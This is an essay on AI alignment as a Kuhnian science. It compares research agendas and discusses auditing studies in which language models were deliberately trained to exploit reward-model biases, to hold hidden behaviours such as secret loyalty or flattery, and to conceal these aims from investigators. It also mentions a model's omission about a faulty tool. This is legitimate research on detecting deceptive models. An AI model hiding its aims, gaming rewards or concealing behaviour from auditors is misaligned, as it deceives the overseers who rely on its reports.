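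Debate does fairly well on the four-part test. Researchers at several companies and universities share it, it supplies puzzles, and they can check solutions clearly by using questions with known answers, which is an advantage over sparse dictionaries. But a newcomer has few solved problems to redo, and most of them are variations on the same quiz.

### Agent foundations and the strength of its formulas

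Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Its best-known formula is for expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's probability given the action times its value to the agent. Researchers also use theorems from logic, such as Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

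This theorem led to a good exemplar. Two programs play a game in which each can cooperate or betray the other. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that both find a proof and cooperate, instead of each waiting forever for the other. Another exemplar, from 2016, is an algorithm for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

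These formulas seem stronger than anything in mechanistic interpretability. Löb's theorem is proven, while the sum of directions is an approximation that fails in known cases. Kuhn also thought that a science generally becomes more powerful as its members acquire more formulas. If a disciplinary matrix consisted only of formulas, agent foundations would have a good claim to be the part of alignment closest to a complete one.

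The difficulty is in applying them, as Newcomb's problem shows. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time. If P(o | a) is the ordinary probability of an outcome given your choice, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. But if P(o | a) should include only what your choice can cause, taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the closed box contains the money, because your choice can't change what is already in it.

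Everyone in this dispute accepts the formula, but they disagree about how its symbols apply to Newcomb's problem. By contrast, physics students learn a shared way to apply f = ma by solving problems such as the pendulum. Even the many agent foundations researchers who would take only the closed box have developed competing theories to explain why.

A similar gap separates the theorems from real AI systems. Agent foundations borrows one of the oldest disciplinary matrices, that of mathematics, whose standards determine whether a proof is correct but not whether the ideal agent in it resembles a trained network. Researchers have no agreed way to identify a language model's U, or to tell whether it has one.

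| | Mechanistic interpretability | Debate | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Activations as sums of directions | Theorem about what a limited judge can settle | Expected utility, Löb's theorem |
| Guiding model | A network made of circuits | A game between equal players | An ideal reasoner |
| Values | Faithfulness, simplicity and, for some, usefulness | Accurate verdicts | Proof and generality |
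| Exemplars | Induction heads, modular addition, the drink circuit | Quizzes with hidden evidence | Cooperating programs, Newcomb's problem |
| Main weakness | Few independent checks on features | Few kinds of solved problem | No agreed link to trained networks |

Mechanistic interpretability is ahead mainly because of its exemplars, which students redo with shared software and researchers have applied to new networks. Its formula is weaker than a theorem, but people can apply it to a real network and find out they were wrong. That is enough to call it the closest of the three to a complete matrix, though debate is not far behind and has the clearer test of success.

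### What would win adherents

If one specialty has the best matrix, that matrix might eventually become the matrix of the whole field. In Kuhn's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, several schools compete until one solves problems they all share in a particularly impressive way. Members of the other schools then join it, and agreement on the solution brings agreement on the theories and methods behind it.

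Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar won over most electricians in this way, though he never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe, continued to reject it and, as Franklin recalled, lived to be almost the last of his sect.

An incomplete theory can therefore unite a field, but only if it solves a problem the other schools care about. Few people outside mechanistic interpretability need to know how a network adds modulo 113, but many would like to know whether a model has a hidden aim. A debate judge could use that information about the debaters, and a company could use it before releasing a model. Detecting hidden aims is probably the best candidate for alignment's Leyden jar, and researchers have tested interpretability tools on it directly.

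### Looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game based on this problem. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human ratings of their answers. The organizers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too, which is good evidence that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores. The organizers also trained it not to admit this aim.

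Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. After exploring it freely, they learned of one of its odd behaviours and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, the only one without access to the training data, did not. The successful teams' breakthrough was finding the few training documents about reward models' mistakes.

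The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that activated, and found one that responded to text about reward models' biases. Anthropic also tried a much simpler method that didn't examine the model's internals, searching the training data for documents similar in meaning to the same sentence, and it worked equally well.

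The autoencoder did better on a harder version of the problem, in which an auditor has seen only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text brings up more recipes. But some of the autoencoder's entries that were active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' biases, and switching those entries on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

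An auditor could do all this without believing in superposition or knowing how to trace a circuit. Other approaches also revealed parts of the secret. When auditors wrote the beginning of the model's answer, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding mentioning reward models. It also concealed less when it had to write the user's side of the conversation. People with no interest in the theory could make use of the tools from mechanistic interpretability, just as they could with the steering that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested.

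Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and later results justified the warning. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, training each on either examples of its behaviour or documents describing it. They then trained the models to resist confessing. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

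With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool, which used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised success to 58.0%. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools that examine or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools made hardly any difference on models that had learned from examples, and sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind of model. This suggests that the success in Anthropic's game depended partly on how its organizers had put the secret into the model.

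Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent rarely used the tool, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or saw the evidence but didn't turn it into the right guess. Better agents may therefore get more out of the same tools.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Real models acquire odd behaviours without anyone intending it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of these behaviours and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program whose function had parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

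They then asked an AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether a particular edit would change a behaviour. The claim that it would change counted as true if the edit shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was at most 15. Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

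None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use each tool. The tools improved some answers, but they misled the predictor about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. Only 0.6% of the true claims had a natural language description that explicitly stated the cause.

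This is a serious result, and Subhash Kantamneni, one of the researchers behind it, had helped develop natural language autoencoders. But the study excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually establish causes by intervening, so the predictor lacked their strongest kind of evidence. The result counts against reading activations as a way to learn causes, but it is much weaker evidence about circuits.

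Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a method that does not use features or circuits. They trained models on the results of such experiments, and the models became substantially better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, even for kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

Mechanistic interpretability has not yet had a success like Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, which helped persuade other electrical researchers to adopt his theory. Its tools have helped uncover some secrets that researchers planted in models, but simpler methods have usually done as well or better. Researchers in other parts of alignment therefore have little reason yet to adopt its formula and guiding model.

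### The growth of specialties

Kuhn came to doubt that the sciences tend to unite. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) says that a revolution usually leaves more specialties than before. Some branch off from an older field, and others appear where two fields overlap. Physical chemistry and molecular biology were both hailed as reunifications of science, but each became another specialty with its own journals, societies and university posts. In *Scientific specialization*, K. Brad Wray (2011) cites a count of specialties in physics that rose from 19 in 1911 to 100 in 1954 and 205 in 1970, doubling about every 17 years.

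Language helps keep specialties apart. In his 1962 book, Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. In 1990, Kuhn added that two such vocabularies can't simply be combined, because their categories cut across each other. A person can learn both, but must always remember which community is speaking.

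Alignment already has words like this, and "explanation" is one of them. In mechanistic interpretability, an explanation of a model's behaviour usually describes the computation inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues use the word for a claim about how the behaviour would change if the prompt changed, and they explicitly exclude the internal computation. Gemma's trouble with "max" and "min" is fully explained in their sense, but not at all in the mechanistic sense.

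Kuhn compared the birth of a specialty to the birth of a biological species. He came to think that barriers to communication help knowledge grow, as isolation helps new species form, and he suggested that trying hard to unify the sciences might even slow them down. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he had not considered that a field might resolve a crisis by splitting, but *The Future of The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2013) emphasizes this idea in his later work. The philosopher Vincenzo Politi argues that forming a specialty is a revolution for the scientists who do it, even if everyone else carries on as before.

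This fits recent events in interpretability rather well. Google DeepMind's pragmatists no longer call their programme mechanistic interpretability, and if they separated from the people who want full understanding, each group could work on its own puzzles.

Auditing, which combines interpretability with behavioural testing, may be becoming a specialty too. It has a first exemplar in Anthropic's auditing game, a benchmark in AuditBench, and a measure of success in how much a tool helps an investigator. Anthropic already writes that it hopes for a mature field of alignment auditing. People once mistook molecular biology for the beginning of a unified biology, so auditing may not be the beginning of a unified alignment field either. Kuhn also thought that nobody can recognize a new specialty until some time after it forms, so it is too early to be confident that auditing is one.

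If he was right, the matrix of mechanistic interpretability will probably become more detailed and harder for outsiders to use, rather than spread to the rest of alignment. That could be good for the study of networks and still leave alignment researchers with the problem of combining what the specialties learn.

### Cooperation without a common theory

Specialists can combine their work without sharing a matrix. In *Trading Zone*, Peter Galison takes this idea from anthropologists who study trade between very different cultures. Two groups can agree on how to exchange goods even if they disagree about what the goods mean. They often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trading, which can grow into a full language called a creole.

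In the early twentieth century, Hendrik Lorentz, Max Abraham and Albert Einstein had very different ideas about the mass of an electron, but they agreed that Walter Kaufmann's experiments with fast electrons were relevant. Einstein worked out predictions that the experimenters could test. Galison concludes that the theorists and experimenters coordinated their work in one small area without having to translate each other's theories.

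His longest example comes from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. Radar used microwaves, whose wavelength is about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the usual theory of circuits didn't work. The field theorist Julian Schwinger began with the full equations of electromagnetism. From the engineers he learned to replace a complicated part with a simple imaginary circuit that behaved the same way from the outside. Neither group took up the other's discipline, but after the war Schwinger used a similar approach in quantum electrodynamics, separating what experiments measure from details that nobody could calculate.

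Galison argues, against Kuhn, that science is strong because it is disunified. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own traditions, which seldom break down at the same time, so work can continue in one while another changes. For alignment, this would mean that a crisis over sparse dictionaries need not disrupt the work of people who use audits. They could replace one tool with another and keep the same models and scoring method.

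The auditing game already works as a small trading zone. A researcher in agent foundations may think of an objective as a utility function, an interpretability researcher as a set of features, and someone who tests behaviour as a pattern in what the model does. They can all accept the organizers' test of whether a team traced the model's behaviour to reward models' mistakes and produced the list of 52. Any group can also use the models that Sheshadri and colleagues released, whatever it thinks is happening inside them.

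The comparison with trading cultures has its limits. The people who ran and played the auditing game already had a lot in common, including their training in machine learning, so their cooperation doesn't show that groups further apart could do the same. Agent foundations has so far had little to offer auditors, because they can't run a theorem about ideal agents on a model. A simple score can also hide disagreement. The same kinds of tools that found planted secrets did not improve predictions about behaviours that arose naturally, and a group that looked only at game scores would have had no warning of this.

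Even so, trade requires much less of alignment than a shared matrix would. The groups would need problems they all recognize and tests they all accept, but they could keep their own formulas.

### What to align AI to

Trade and specialization may not solve some problems, because no group can turn them into puzzles. Kuhn thought normal science progresses quickly in part because scientists concentrate on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. They dismiss other problems as metaphysical, as a matter for another discipline, or as too difficult to be worth the time. A paradigm can therefore insulate a community from socially important problems, though Kuhn also thought such problems can be a distraction.

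The question of what an AI system should be aligned to may be a problem of this kind. People disagree about whether a model should follow its developer, its user or some wider idea of the public good when these conflict. There may be no solution that everyone can accept, and researchers have no agreed rules for recognizing one. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can make steady progress for years without addressing this question.

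Understanding a network's computation would not settle the question. The hidden behaviours in AuditBench include flattery, secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation and concern for animal welfare. A perfect account of the model with the concern for animals could show which parts produce it and which prompts trigger it, but not whether the model ought to have it. The researchers could count the concern as a hidden problem because they had put it there themselves. Modular addition is different, because the right answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

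Interpretability can still help make a target precise when the target refers to what goes on inside a model. Honesty is the clearest case. If an honest model is one that asserts only what it represents as true, developers need an account of what it means for a network to represent something as true. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculation tool and gave its own correct answer without mentioning the conflict. Whether this omission was dishonest depends partly on what the model represented at the time, which researchers can investigate. How much honesty should count against kindness or obedience is a separate question.

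Researchers might also discover that a proposed target doesn't fit the networks people build. If a model's behaviour came from thousands of separate habits rather than anything like a single goal, "give it the right goal" would be a poor description of the task. That result would matter a great deal to agent foundations and could bring two parts of alignment closer together.

The other two agendas don't supply a target either. Debate comes nearest because it offers a procedure in which the right answer is the one a judge accepts after hearing both sides, but somebody still has to choose the judge. In agent foundations, the formula for expected utility works for any utility function U, so it doesn't determine which U to choose.

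Kuhn also says that scientists in a mature field let only their fellow specialists judge their results, and that one of their strongest unwritten rules forbids appeals to heads of state or the general public. This rule works well for deciding whether a circuit is correct, but it fits alignment as a whole badly, because the people who have to live with powerful AI systems have a claim to be heard on what those systems should do.

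For that reason, medicine may be a better model for a unified alignment field than physics. Kuhn treats medicine, technology and law as exceptions to his account of how a first paradigm turns a group into a profession, because these fields exist mainly to meet a social need. Doctors rely on chemistry and physiology, which each have their own matrix, but they can't learn from either what a patient wants from treatment.
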